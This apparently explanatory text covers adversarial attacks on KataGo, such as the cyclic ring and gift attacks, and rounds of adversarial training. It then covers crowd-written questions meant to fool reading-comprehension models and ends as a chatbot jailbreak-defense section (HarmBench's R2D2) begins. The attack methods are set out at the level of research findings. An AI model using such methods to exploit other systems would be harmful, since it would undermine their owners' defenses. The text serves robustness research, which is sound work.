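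### KataGo and its search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, each trying to control more of the board. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is a Go program with public code that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program also searches ahead:

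1. Starting from the current position, it follows the moves that look most promising so far until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. It runs the network on that position.
3. It passes the result back to every position along the path, which can change the moves that look promising.
4. It repeats this a set number of times and then chooses a move.

A visit is one pass of the program's search through possible moves. More visits make the program play better but take longer. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024 need only 64 visits per move to exceed the highest rating any human has reached.

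### The cyclic attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. It learned much as KataGo had, except that it played a frozen copy of KataGo (the victim) instead of itself, learned only from its own moves, and used the victim's network to predict replies when it searched ahead. This requires what they call gray-box access, where the attacker can run the victim's network on any position but can't see its weights. The adversary began against weak versions of the victim and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

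The first adversary won by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo that prevented early passes, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. But the same training, run against the patched program, produced a new attack.

In this cyclic attack, the adversary lets KataGo form a ring around a group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring. When the adversary fills the ring's last liberty, it captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

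The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but with 600 visits per move it won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a data-center GPU, or about 10% of what Tseng and colleagues estimate for KataGo.

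Two other superhuman Go programs had the same weakness as KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the game records and, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games.

### Why Go should favor the defender

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be an easy place to build a robust system. On average, Go programs play far better than any human, which was not true of image classifiers or language models in 2024. An attacker has few options, since each turn allows at most 361 placements or a pass. Because Go is played between opponents, self-play already trains a program against an opponent trying to win, and playing well doesn't conflict with being hard to exploit. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial image task, by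 contrast, a model that resisted one distortion was necessarily vulnerable to another.

People can also describe the flaw and how to counter it. The group inside the ring has few liberties and cannot be defended, so the ring's owner only has to capture it in time. Tseng and colleagues report that an amateur can do this virtually 100% of the time.

No Go program plays perfectly, so they needed a standard short of never losing. One of theirs is the cost of training a successful adversary:

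$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{\pi_{\mathrm{adv}}}\ \{\,C(\pi_{\mathrm{adv}})\ :\ \Pr[\pi_{\mathrm{adv}}\text{ beats }\pi]\ge 1-p\,\}$$

Here π is the defended program, π_adv is an adversary that uses no more computing power per move than π does, and *C* is the computing power spent on training the adversary. A copy of π beats π half the time, so with *p* at 50%, the *C* required never exceeds the computing power used to train π. An adversary that wins most games after training with a tenth of that computing power is strong evidence that π has a weakness. Nobody can try every adversary, so experiments can only give an upper bound on *R*.

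### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. As Go players online found more such positions, he added them, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. This training worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a KataGo network playing with only 32 visits.

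Adversaries trained further against the new networks did much better. The table shows their win rates. Its compute figures include all training of the adversary and its predecessors, as a share of the compute used to train the victim.

| KataGo network | Adversary | Share of victim's compute | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at more visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no adversarial training | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
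| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic, larger ring | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The December 2023 network had received about 3.3 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 one, and the May 2024 network 4.7 times as much. The adversaries' win rates at 4,096 visits rose over that time. There is no sign that more of the same training made KataGo safer, though the rise doesn't mean that it got weaker, because the adversaries had different training budgets and luck. In 2023, Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would make exploiting KataGo take too much compute.

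Each fix worked against the attack it was made for. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the network's training had left fewer attacks that worked. In February 2024, Wu added positions from that adversary to the training data, and by May its win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network for another 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network, which produced the attack with the larger, oblong ring. They stopped the run before the adversary's win rate leveled off.

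The larger-ring attack also worked on the December 2023 network, where it won 35% of games at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against that network. So the weakness already existed before Wu added positions in February, and those positions did not cover it.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also wanted attacks that weren't cyclic, so they started one adversary from an early version of the original, saved before it had learned to build rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. This adversary learned to exploit a different blunder. KataGo places a stone that lets the adversary capture two, in a spot where KataGo would normally capture one back. But the rules forbid any move that repeats an earlier board position, and the recapture would repeat one. The adversary therefore plays there first and revives a group that had been as good as captured.

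This gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, and training it took 6% as much compute as training the victim. KataGo's network receives an input that marks which moves the repetition rule forbids, so it had the information it needed. Even without the rule, KataGo would have gained nothing from the gift.

The attack was also fragile. Its win rate fell sharply above 1,024 visits, and it won no games against the June 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits. But the training against rings may not have caused the weakness. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, which suggests that the adversary had specialized in leading one network into them. After he added gift positions to the training, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

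### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo trained on few cyclic positions, which people had to write by hand. Tseng and colleagues automated the process and trained more heavily on attacks, starting from the June 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained the victim until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped improving. The victim played 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself, to keep its general strength. They then trained the adversary against the improved victim. They ran nine rounds.

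In every round the victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, though it seldom reached 100%. The final victim also beat all the earlier adversaries. It remained far stronger than any human but lost some strength in ordinary play, winning about a third of its games against the network it started from when both used 4,096 visits.

The ninth adversary, trained after the last round of defense, won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its whole line of training used 26% as much compute as the victim's, which includes the compute for the adversaries used to harden the victim.

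Tseng and colleagues then trained two more adversaries without access to the victims from earlier rounds. One started from the same early version as the gift adversary but still arrived at a cyclic attack. It leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, which the victim fails to take. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, with just under 5% as much compute as the victim. The other started from the original cyclic adversary and passes on its first few moves. It won 91% at 512 visits, with 9% as much compute as the victim. With more search, at 4,096 visits, their win rates fell to 4% and 5%.

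The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight also did badly, especially once their victims used 16 visits or more. They had probably got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. The ninth adversary beat all nine victims, including the three that these adversaries had struggled against. A developer who stopped after round five or six could therefore have wrongly concluded that the defense worked.

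### Changing the network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to cyclic attacks probably all used convolutional neural networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighboring patches. Wu suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant points on the board directly, so it might avoid the problem.

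Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a vision transformer from scratch by self-play, with no adversarial training. Training took 563 GPU-days, much less than KataGo's, and the program learned more slowly than a convolutional network would have. They estimate that with 65,536 visits per move it plays at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

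The original adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. This was the only attack that needed a lot of training compute relative to its target. The adversary's total training, including the original's, used 467% as much compute as the transformer's, and the extra training alone used 73% as much.

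Tseng and colleagues also constructed a cyclic position on an 11-by-11 board, where seeing the whole board should be easy. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped a single stone to break the cycle, the estimate fell to 1.7%. The type of network therefore doesn't explain the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that none of its opponents ever challenges.

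A later paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), reports a result that looks more hopeful for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. This network and a purely convolutional one each had ten blocks of layers and learned from a million games by strong human players, again without any attacks in the data. Both then played the original cyclic adversary from 24 openings in which the ring already existed. The adversary won 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one.

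That is an improvement against one fixed adversary, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network. The plain transformer had an even lower loss rate, 2.5%, when it first played the original adversary, though those games began from ordinary starting positions. After the adversary trained against it, the transformer lost 78% of games.

### Failing close to the training data

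Except for the gift attack, every adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained against a defended Go program won by capturing a ring of stones. The rings differed in size, shape and position, and especially in the group inside, which could be large, small, diamond-shaped or locked in a repeating exchange of captures. People hardly notice these differences when they defend, because capturing the inside group works against every version. The networks did not learn this general defense, so they learned to beat each version of the attack and then lost to the next.

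In the terms of the earlier chatbot example, these are new examples from a known family, the closest kind of unseen attack. Wang and colleagues had described cyclic attacks before anyone trained the later adversaries, so the family was not redrawn after the fact. The stricter claim about adversarial training still allows it to protect against the family used in training, but in Go it did so only partly.

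The near-absence of other attacks doesn't prove that none exist. Most of the later adversaries started from ones that already built rings, so their training did little to push them toward other attacks. Only two started from the version that hadn't learned to build rings, and one of those found the gift attack. The nine rounds of training had the same bias, because each adversary was developed from the previous one and the victim trained against a single lineage. Tseng and colleagues name a lack of diversity in training and the poor generalization of the defenses as the two main gaps.

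The training carried over to some unseen attacks when the attacker hadn't adapted to the defended program. The victims got steadily better, up to the fourth, at beating an adversary they hadn't trained against, which had been trained against KataGo's December 2023 network. That adversary won only 5% of games against the final victim. The adversary that won 81% against the final victim won 4% against the December 2023 network at 256 visits. But the ninth adversary from the iterated training won 66% against that network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, without any training on it. A defended program may therefore withstand most ring attacks built for other programs and still lose to one built for it.

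There is some evidence that adversarial training changes the relevant part of the network. Wang and colleagues compared a KataGo network with an adversarially trained one on two boards that differ by one stone, one with a ring and one without. In one layer, a few channels (groups of units) responded strongly to the ring, and adversarial training shifted these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This evidence comes from a single pair of boards and fits a partial fix better than a complete one.

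### What the training did buy

Defending against a known attack takes little compute. In the first of the nine rounds, the victim's win rate against the original adversary leveled off after 14 GPU-days, while creating that adversary took 2,223 GPU-days. Over all nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defense. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and that the obstacle is the compute needed to find them.

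Search also became more useful. The original adversary beat the undefended KataGo most of the time even at 10 million visits, whereas the two attacks trained outside the nine rounds were nearly useless at 4,096. This is progress if a defense counts as holding whenever it makes attacks harder. But the ninth adversary never trained against a victim using more than 512 visits and still won 42% of games at 65,536, so the failure of other attacks at high visits doesn't show that the final victim is safe there. Training an adversary is also unpredictable. The original one made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked.

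An attack's compute as a share of the victim's also depends heavily on what the victim's total includes. The final victim's 28,296 GPU-days include 21,681 spent on ordinary Go training before the hardening began. The other 6,615 went to the original adversary, the eight adversaries that followed it and the victim's own defensive training. The attack took 1,401 GPU-days, which is "under 5%" of the full total but about 21% of the compute spent on making the program robust.

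Once someone has found an attack, others may be able to carry it out by hand. Pelrine reproduced several this way against the December 2023 network. The narrow cyclic attack took him over 20 attempts at 512 visits, so the training had probably made it harder for humans as well. The attack with the larger ring worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The gift attack worked for him only at a single visit and failed at 256 and 512. The transformer was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits.

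In all of these attacks, the victim stays frozen while the adversary trains. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program as attackers learn. Wu's patches offer some support for this, since KataGo learned to resist the December 2023 adversary faster than it had learned to resist the original one. Attackers would have a harder time if they had to practice against a changing program, but anyone can download a KataGo network and practice against a frozen copy.

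## Reading-comprehension models trained on questions written to fool them

Algorithms generated the attacks in the image and Go experiments, but people can also write them, and most people can come up with a question that confuses a language model. Between 2019 and 2021, several research groups paid crowd workers to write such questions and trained models on the results. The workers wrote fair questions that another person could answer, and an attack succeeded if the model gave a wrong answer, rather than a forbidden one.

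The models in these studies could only pick out an answer or a label, so their scores are of historical interest, and a modern chatbot might respond differently to the same kind of data. But developers still have reason to collect attacks from people, because people outdid the algorithms in the 2025 competition that Nasr and his co-workers ran. These older studies also randomly assigned people to write either attacks or ordinary questions, a comparison missing from the image and Go work.

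### Writing against a model

In the standard test of reading comprehension, a model gets a passage and a question and has to mark the words in the passage that answer it. By 2019, models did very well on SQuAD, a large collection of such questions about Wikipedia articles. Researchers suspected that they often succeeded by shallow means, such as looking for the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, collected questions on which such methods would fail:

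1. A worker reads a passage, writes a question about it and highlights the answer.
2. A model reads the same passage and question and marks its own answer.
3. A program compares the two answers by the words they share.
4. If the answers overlap enough, the model wins and the worker tries another question. Otherwise the question goes into the dataset.

The comparison uses a score called F1. With *a*ₕ for the human's answer and *a*ₘ for the model's,

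$$F_1=\frac{2\times(\text{words in both answers})}{(\text{words in } a_h)+(\text{words in } a_m)}$$

If the worker highlights "New York" and the model marks "New York City", F1 is 4/5, or 80%. The model wins whenever F1 is above 40%, so a worker can't win just because the model marked a slightly different phrase. For trained models, researchers usually report the stricter exact-match score, the percentage of questions where the model's answer is the same as the human's. All the reading-comprehension scores below are exact-match scores.

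The collection model is the model that workers try to fool. Bartolo and colleagues ran the procedure with three collection models. BiDAF, the weakest, dates from before researchers pretrained large networks on general text. BERT and RoBERTa are both pretrained, and RoBERTa is the stronger. Workers fooled BiDAF in 59.4% of attempts, BERT in 47.1% and RoBERTa in 44.0%.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, explain the hope behind the method. If a model relies on a shortcut, people will find questions where the shortcut fails. Training on those questions should remove it, so people will have to find another. This can be repeated indefinitely, with the model getting stronger and the questions harder each round.

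### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues used this method for three rounds on natural language inference, a task in which the model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. Workers got a passage and one of the three labels, and tried to write a statement that fit the label but would be mislabeled by the model. They had up to 5 tries per passage in the first round and 10 in the later ones. Other workers checked the statements that fooled the model.

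The collection model in the first round was BERT. In the second it was a group of RoBERTa models that had also trained on the first round's data, and in the third a similar group that had trained on the data from both earlier rounds. Each round had its own test set, made up only of checked statements that had fooled that round's model. BERT labeled these percentages of the test statements correctly:

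| BERT trained on | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| Ordinary data and round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| Ordinary data and rounds 1–2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| Ordinary data and rounds 1–3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |

Guessing scores about 33%. The first cell is zero because the first test contains only statements that this BERT model got wrong. Training on each round's data clearly helped on that round's test but helped much less on the next one. Training on round 1 raised BERT's score on round 2 by 3.7 points, and training on rounds 1 and 2 left it no better than guessing on round 3. The later tests are hard partly because they contain only statements that fooled a model already trained on the earlier rounds. In that respect they resemble the later adversaries in Go.

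Workers' success rates, a more direct measure of how hard the models were to fool, also fell. In round 1, 18.3% of workers' statements fooled the model and passed the check, compared with 8.1% in round 2. But round 2 replaced BERT with RoBERTa, which was a stronger model to begin with. Rounds 2 and 3 are easier to compare because both used RoBERTa, and the main change was about 45,000 more training examples. Between those rounds, the success rate on Wikipedia passages fell only from 8.1% to 6.9%.

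The scores on the later tests may also overstate what the models learned. A RoBERTa model trained on all three rounds scored 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3. Another copy, which was given only the statements without the passages, scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Nobody can know whether a passage supports a statement without reading the passage, so the second copy must have relied on hints in how workers phrase true and false statements. Nie and colleagues think the test statements are too hard for the models of the time.

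Training on the new data barely changed RoBERTa's accuracy on two standard collections. On a set of six stress tests that other researchers had built, its score rose from 62.1% to 80.6% for numerical reasoning and by about 4 or 5 points for antonyms. The scores for negation, misspelled words, extra length and word overlap changed by less than a point. In a sample of the round 1 and round 2 statements, about a third relied on numbers, so the largest gain came in a skill that the workers had often targeted.

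### Weak and strong collection models

Developers replace their models often, so they need to know whether data collected against one model is any use for the next. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each of their three collections and compared it with a copy that trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages:

| RoBERTa trained on | SQuAD test | Questions that fooled BiDAF | Questions that fooled BERT | Questions that fooled RoBERTa |
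|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 68.6 | 37.7 | 20.8 | 11.0 |
| Questions that fooled BiDAF | 64.8 | 48.0 | 40.0 | 29.0 |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 59.5 | 45.4 | 38.4 | 28.2 |
| Questions that fooled RoBERTa | 56.2 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 30.2 |

Training on questions that fooled BiDAF, a much weaker model than RoBERTa, raised the score on questions that fooled RoBERTa from 11.0 to 29.0, nearly as much as training on questions that fooled RoBERTa itself. These are new examples of a known kind of attack, since in every case a paid person wrote a fair question about a passage while seeing a model's answers. For this kind of attack, it mattered little which model the questions were written to fool, which is a better result than the Go experiments would suggest.

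The first column shows that RoBERTa did worse on ordinary SQuAD questions when its training questions had been written to fool a stronger model. Training on the adversarial questions in addition to all 87,599 SQuAD training questions avoided this. When the added questions were those that had fooled RoBERTa, its SQuAD score changed little, from 73.2 to 73.5, while its score on such questions rose from 16.1 to 34.7.

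Some questions fool a model only because of chance differences in its training. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model used to collect the questions on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The original BERT had by design answered none of its test questions correctly, but the retrained copies got 18.9% of them right. Any study that reports improvement from zero on such a set should subtract a gain of this size before crediting the new training data.

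The SQuAD questions came from an earlier project with its own workers and instructions, so differences between the rows of the table could come from the people, the pay or the instructions as well as from the presence of a model.

### A randomized comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed this problem in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, the second tried to fool ELECTRA, another pretrained network of about the same strength, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three groups wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article.

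Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions. Workers in the first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, which could double their pay. A fourth group checked about a fifth of the questions. In all, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions in seven months, at a cost of about $50,000.

The number of questions that fooled the model would vary by passage, so Kaushik and colleagues matched the training sets passage by passage. If three of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, the first set took those three, the second took three of the five at random, and the third took three that the free writers composed about the same passage. This produced three sets of about 11,300 training questions each for BERT, and three of about 14,600 each for ELECTRA.

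The second set separates two effects that other studies combine. Comparing it with the free writers' questions shows the effect of trying to fool a model, and comparing it with the first set shows the effect of then keeping only the questions that succeeded.

They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set, ten times per combination, and averaged the scores. The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores on the three adversarial collections from *Beat the AI*, which none of these workers had seen. The last three rows are for RoBERTa models also trained on the 23,100 questions that the collection models started with.

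| RoBERTa trained on | Questions that fooled RoBERTa | Questions that fooled BERT | Questions that fooled BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 21.9 | 30.2 | 46.3 |
| Random sample from workers trying to fool BERT | 21.3 | 31.3 | 48.0 |
| Questions written freely | 12.8 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Original data and questions that fooled BERT | 25.2 | 35.9 | 49.6 |
| Original data and random sample | 24.6 | 35.7 | 50.6 |
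| Original data and questions written freely | 16.1 | 26.6 | 43.4 |

In their text, Kaushik and colleagues report that the BERT-fooling questions had an advantage of 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points over the freely written ones, which matches the last three rows. Without the original data, the advantage was 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points. Either way, the gain is real, and it extended to questions that other workers had written against other models. But it is modest in absolute terms, because RoBERTa still missed about three-quarters of the questions in the hardest collection.

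### Twelve outside datasets

The same models then answered questions from twelve datasets that a 2019 competition had brought together. Most of these contain ordinary questions from sources unlike the training data, so they test whether a model has become a better reader in general. RoBERTa's exact-match scores, without the original data, were:

| Dataset | Kind of question | Fooled BERT | Random sample from workers trying to fool BERT | Written freely |
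|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | Biomedical | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 31.4 | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| HotpotQA | Facts from two articles | 46.5 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| Natural Questions | Web searches | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| NewsQA | News stories | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| RACE | School exams | 28.2 | 31.6 | 29.5 |
| Relation Extraction | Facts about people and things | 67.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 |
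| SearchQA | Quiz-show clues | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| SQuAD | Wikipedia articles | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| TextbookQA | School science | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| Average of the twelve | | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

On eleven of the twelve datasets, RoBERTa did worse after training on questions written to fool BERT than after training on freely written ones. The exception was DROP, whose questions had also been collected against a model. BERT did worse with the questions written to fool it on all twelve datasets, averaging 23.4, compared with 33.2 for the freely written ones. ELECTRA averaged 29.5 with the BERT-fooling questions and 35.9 with the freely written ones, and did better with the former only on DROP.

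A developer who tested only on adversarial questions would have concluded that the training made the model more robust, but on the outside datasets the training would have looked like a mistake. These results are compatible because the adversarial collections measure resistance to a known family of attack, while the outside datasets measure performance on ordinary inputs. The loss on the outside datasets is harder to excuse than image classifiers' loss on untouched pictures, because people had expected harder questions to teach better reading.

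Much of the harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. RoBERTa trained on those questions averaged 5.9 points lower than RoBERTa trained on freely written ones, but the gap was only 1.3 points when it was trained on a random sample of the same workers' questions. On the adversarial collections, training on the random sample worked about as well as training on the questions that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

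Adding the original training data further reduced the loss in performance on the outside datasets. With it, RoBERTa averaged 47.0 on those datasets after training on the random sample and 47.7 after training on free questions, while its advantage on the adversarial collections stayed at 7 to 9 points. Mixing ordinary data with unfiltered attacks therefore nearly removed the trade-off for RoBERTa. ELECTRA's gains on the adversarial collections, however, were no longer statistically significant once the original data was included.

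### What the workers stopped asking

The writers' habits suggest why successful attacks make poor general training data. Workers who are paid per success soon notice what the model is good at and stop asking about it. In held-out sets of about 1,130 questions each, writers who did not have to fool a model began 148 questions with "when" and 220 with "who", while the questions that fooled BERT included only 50 with "when" and 159 with "who". BERT answers questions about dates and people easily, but they are common in ordinary datasets, and a model trained on successful attacks gets little practice on them.

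The workers trying to fool BERT also wrote more questions of a kind it handled badly. In samples of 100 questions, 18 of theirs required reasoning about numbers, compared with 7 from the workers who wrote freely. DROP consists largely of such questions, which probably helps explain why it was the exception. As in *Adversarial NLI*, the training helped on the kinds of examples the attackers had concentrated on.

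Kaushik and colleagues suggest having workers edit an existing question until the model fails, which would keep the mix of topics closer to that of ordinary questions. They did not test this.

### What a model learns from its own failures

The results suggest that training on adversarial data helps the model that the workers attacked (the collection model) less than it helps other models, even though the data covers exactly that model's weak points. The next table gives exact-match scores on held-out questions that fooled the collection model.

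| Collection model | Trained model | Trained on questions that fooled the collection model | Trained on questions written freely | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT | 34.4 | 33.6 | 0.8 |
| BERT | ELECTRA | 40.2 | 39.2 | 1.0 |
| BERT | RoBERTa | 49.2 | 42.9 | 6.3 |
| ELECTRA | BERT | 25.1 | 23.1 | 2.0 |
| ELECTRA | ELECTRA | 26.4 | 24.5 | 1.9 |
| ELECTRA | RoBERTa | 65.3 | 61.0 | 4.3 |

BERT's 0.8-point gain on questions of the kind it had trained on is not evidence of improvement, because its score varied by about 5 points between training runs. ELECTRA's 1.9-point gain is also within the usual variation between runs. On the three collections from *Beat the AI*, ELECTRA did no better after training on questions that had fooled it than after training on freely written ones. On the questions that fooled RoBERTa, for example, it scored 10.2 and 10.3 respectively.

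The BERT model that the workers attacked answered none of the questions that fooled it, by construction. After training on free-writing questions, which workers wrote without a model to attack, BERT answered 33.6% of the questions that had fooled the original model, compared with 34.4% after adversarial training. Nearly all of the improvement came from having any new questions of this style. Without the free-writing control, a study would have credited the whole gain to adversarial training.

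Only RoBERTa clearly gained from adversarial data, and none of the questions in this study were written to fool it. That could mean that a model learns little from questions that fooled it. Or RoBERTa may just be a better learner, since BERT and ELECTRA gained about equally little from questions that fooled ELECTRA. Without questions written to fool RoBERTa, Kaushik and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

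The other studies did, and they partly support the first explanation. When Bartolo and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD and all three of their collections, RoBERTa did better on the questions that fooled BERT (55.1 against 52.1), but BERT did slightly better on those that fooled RoBERTa (43.0 against 41.6). In *Adversarial NLI*, with identical training data, RoBERTa led BERT by 16.4 points on the test that workers had written against BERT, but by less than one point on the two tests they had written against RoBERTa.

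One explanation is that each type of network has weaknesses that more examples don't fix, and BiDAF is the clearest case. After training on questions that had fooled it, BiDAF scored 5.3 on more such questions, down from 7.1 when trained on SQuAD data, and its score on SQuAD fell from 40.9 to 11.5. RoBERTa learned a lot from the same questions, so the limit was probably in BiDAF and not in the data.

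### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues kept their collection models fixed, so workers could exploit the same weak points throughout. In principle, updating the model should force workers to look for new weak points. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested what happens when the updating continues for a long time.

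Running twenty rounds over a whole language task would have taken years, so they shrank the task. They chose ten paragraphs from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Workers wrote statements about these paragraphs, and a model judged whether each one followed from its paragraph or not. There were three groups:

- One wrote without a model.
- One wrote against a RoBERTa model that never changed.
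- One wrote against a RoBERTa model that trained on all of that group's data after every round.

Each group wrote 550 statements per round, or 11,000 over all rounds. At least three other workers labeled each statement without seeing the writer's label, and the researchers discarded statements whose labels disagreed too much. This left between 6,911 and 7,684 statements per group, with the fewest in the group with the updated model. All three final models started from the same RoBERTa model, already trained on large collections of ordinary inference data.

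For the separate test set, three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 statements about the same ten paragraphs, covering a wide range of reasoning, without a model involved. They removed 21 on which too many workers disagreed with the intended label. People labeled the rest correctly 93.2% of the time.

After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was the most accurate, but it improved little after that, while the others kept improving. After twenty rounds, the model trained on dynamic data (written against the updated model) reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which puts that model at about 79%. The model trained on data written against the unchanging model scored between the two. All these differences were statistically significant.

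This is a better result than any in the randomized study, because the experts' statements weren't attacks. Data written to fool one model improved performance on questions written without a model to fool. Part of the benefit carried over to another network, ALBERT, which scored 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the static adversarial data and 85.8% with the dynamic data. The gap was about half as large as for RoBERTa, so some of the advantage was specific to the kind of model the workers attacked.

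Differences in the statements may explain the gain. Those written against the updated model were longer, had more complex grammar and resembled each other less. Their grammar grew more complex over the rounds, while the grammar in the other two groups stayed about the same. Their wording also gave fewer hints about the label. A model that saw the statements but not the paragraphs guessed the label correctly 69.7% of the time for the dynamic data and 75.4% for the ordinary data.

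### Where the two studies differ

The number of rounds explains part of the disagreement. Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, and the longer study also found that ordinary data worked better in its first four rounds. A few hundred hard and unusual examples may be difficult to learn from, while a large and varied set of them covers more cases. Variety also mattered for the Claude agents that Chen and colleagues studied in 2026.

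Differences between the test sets explain at least as much. The experts wrote about the same ten paragraphs as the training data, which had roughly 700 statements per paragraph. The twelve outside datasets in the randomized study differ from the training data in topic, source and style. When Wallace and colleagues tested their final models on outside data, including HANS, a set built to catch models that rely on shared words, the advantage disappeared, and all three models scored about the same as the RoBERTa model they had started from. Twenty rounds of attack improved the model on the ten paragraphs but not on the outside data.

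| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Collection model | Fixed | Fixed in one group, updated 20 times in another |
| Passages in the training data | 3,412 (BERT sets) | 10 |
| Training examples per set | About 11,300 or 14,600 | About 7,000 |
| Test where adversarial data helped | Questions that fooled other models | Experts' statements about the training passages |
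| Effect on outside data | Usually worse | About the same |

Outside performance may have fallen in the randomized study but not in the longer one because of what else the models trained on. The final models in the longer study had first trained on large ordinary collections, so the new data added to what they had already learned. In the main comparison of the randomized study, the networks learned to answer questions from the adversarial data alone. Adding ordinary questions narrowed RoBERTa's gap on outside data for the unfiltered sample, but with the BERT-fooling questions it was still 5.5 points behind on average. Keeping only the questions that fooled a model may therefore do damage that ordinary data doesn't repair.

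Neither study had new workers attack the final models from all its groups, which would have been the most direct test of robustness. The closest evidence is the rate at which workers fooled the models during the twenty rounds, which fell for the updated model and stayed roughly constant for the fixed one. But those workers wrote about the same ten paragraphs in every round, and the updated model had trained on thousands of statements about them.

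Each example written against a model also cost Wallace and colleagues about twice as much as an ordinary one, because workers needed longer to write and check it. They argue that the extra money was still well spent, since the ordinary data had stopped helping. This holds for ten paragraphs about which the ordinary writers had few new questions left to ask. With thousands of passages, those writers would take much longer to run out of questions, and the crossover might come after far more than four rounds. Wallace and colleagues call for the same experiment on more passages.

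## A chatbot trained against an automated jailbreak search

Paid writers need minutes for each attack, so a developer can't have them attack a model again after every training update, but an algorithm can do this. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built a jailbreak search into a chatbot's training and called the method R2D2, for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense. They then attacked the finished chatbot with sixteen methods, only one of which had generated the training attacks.

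### The search

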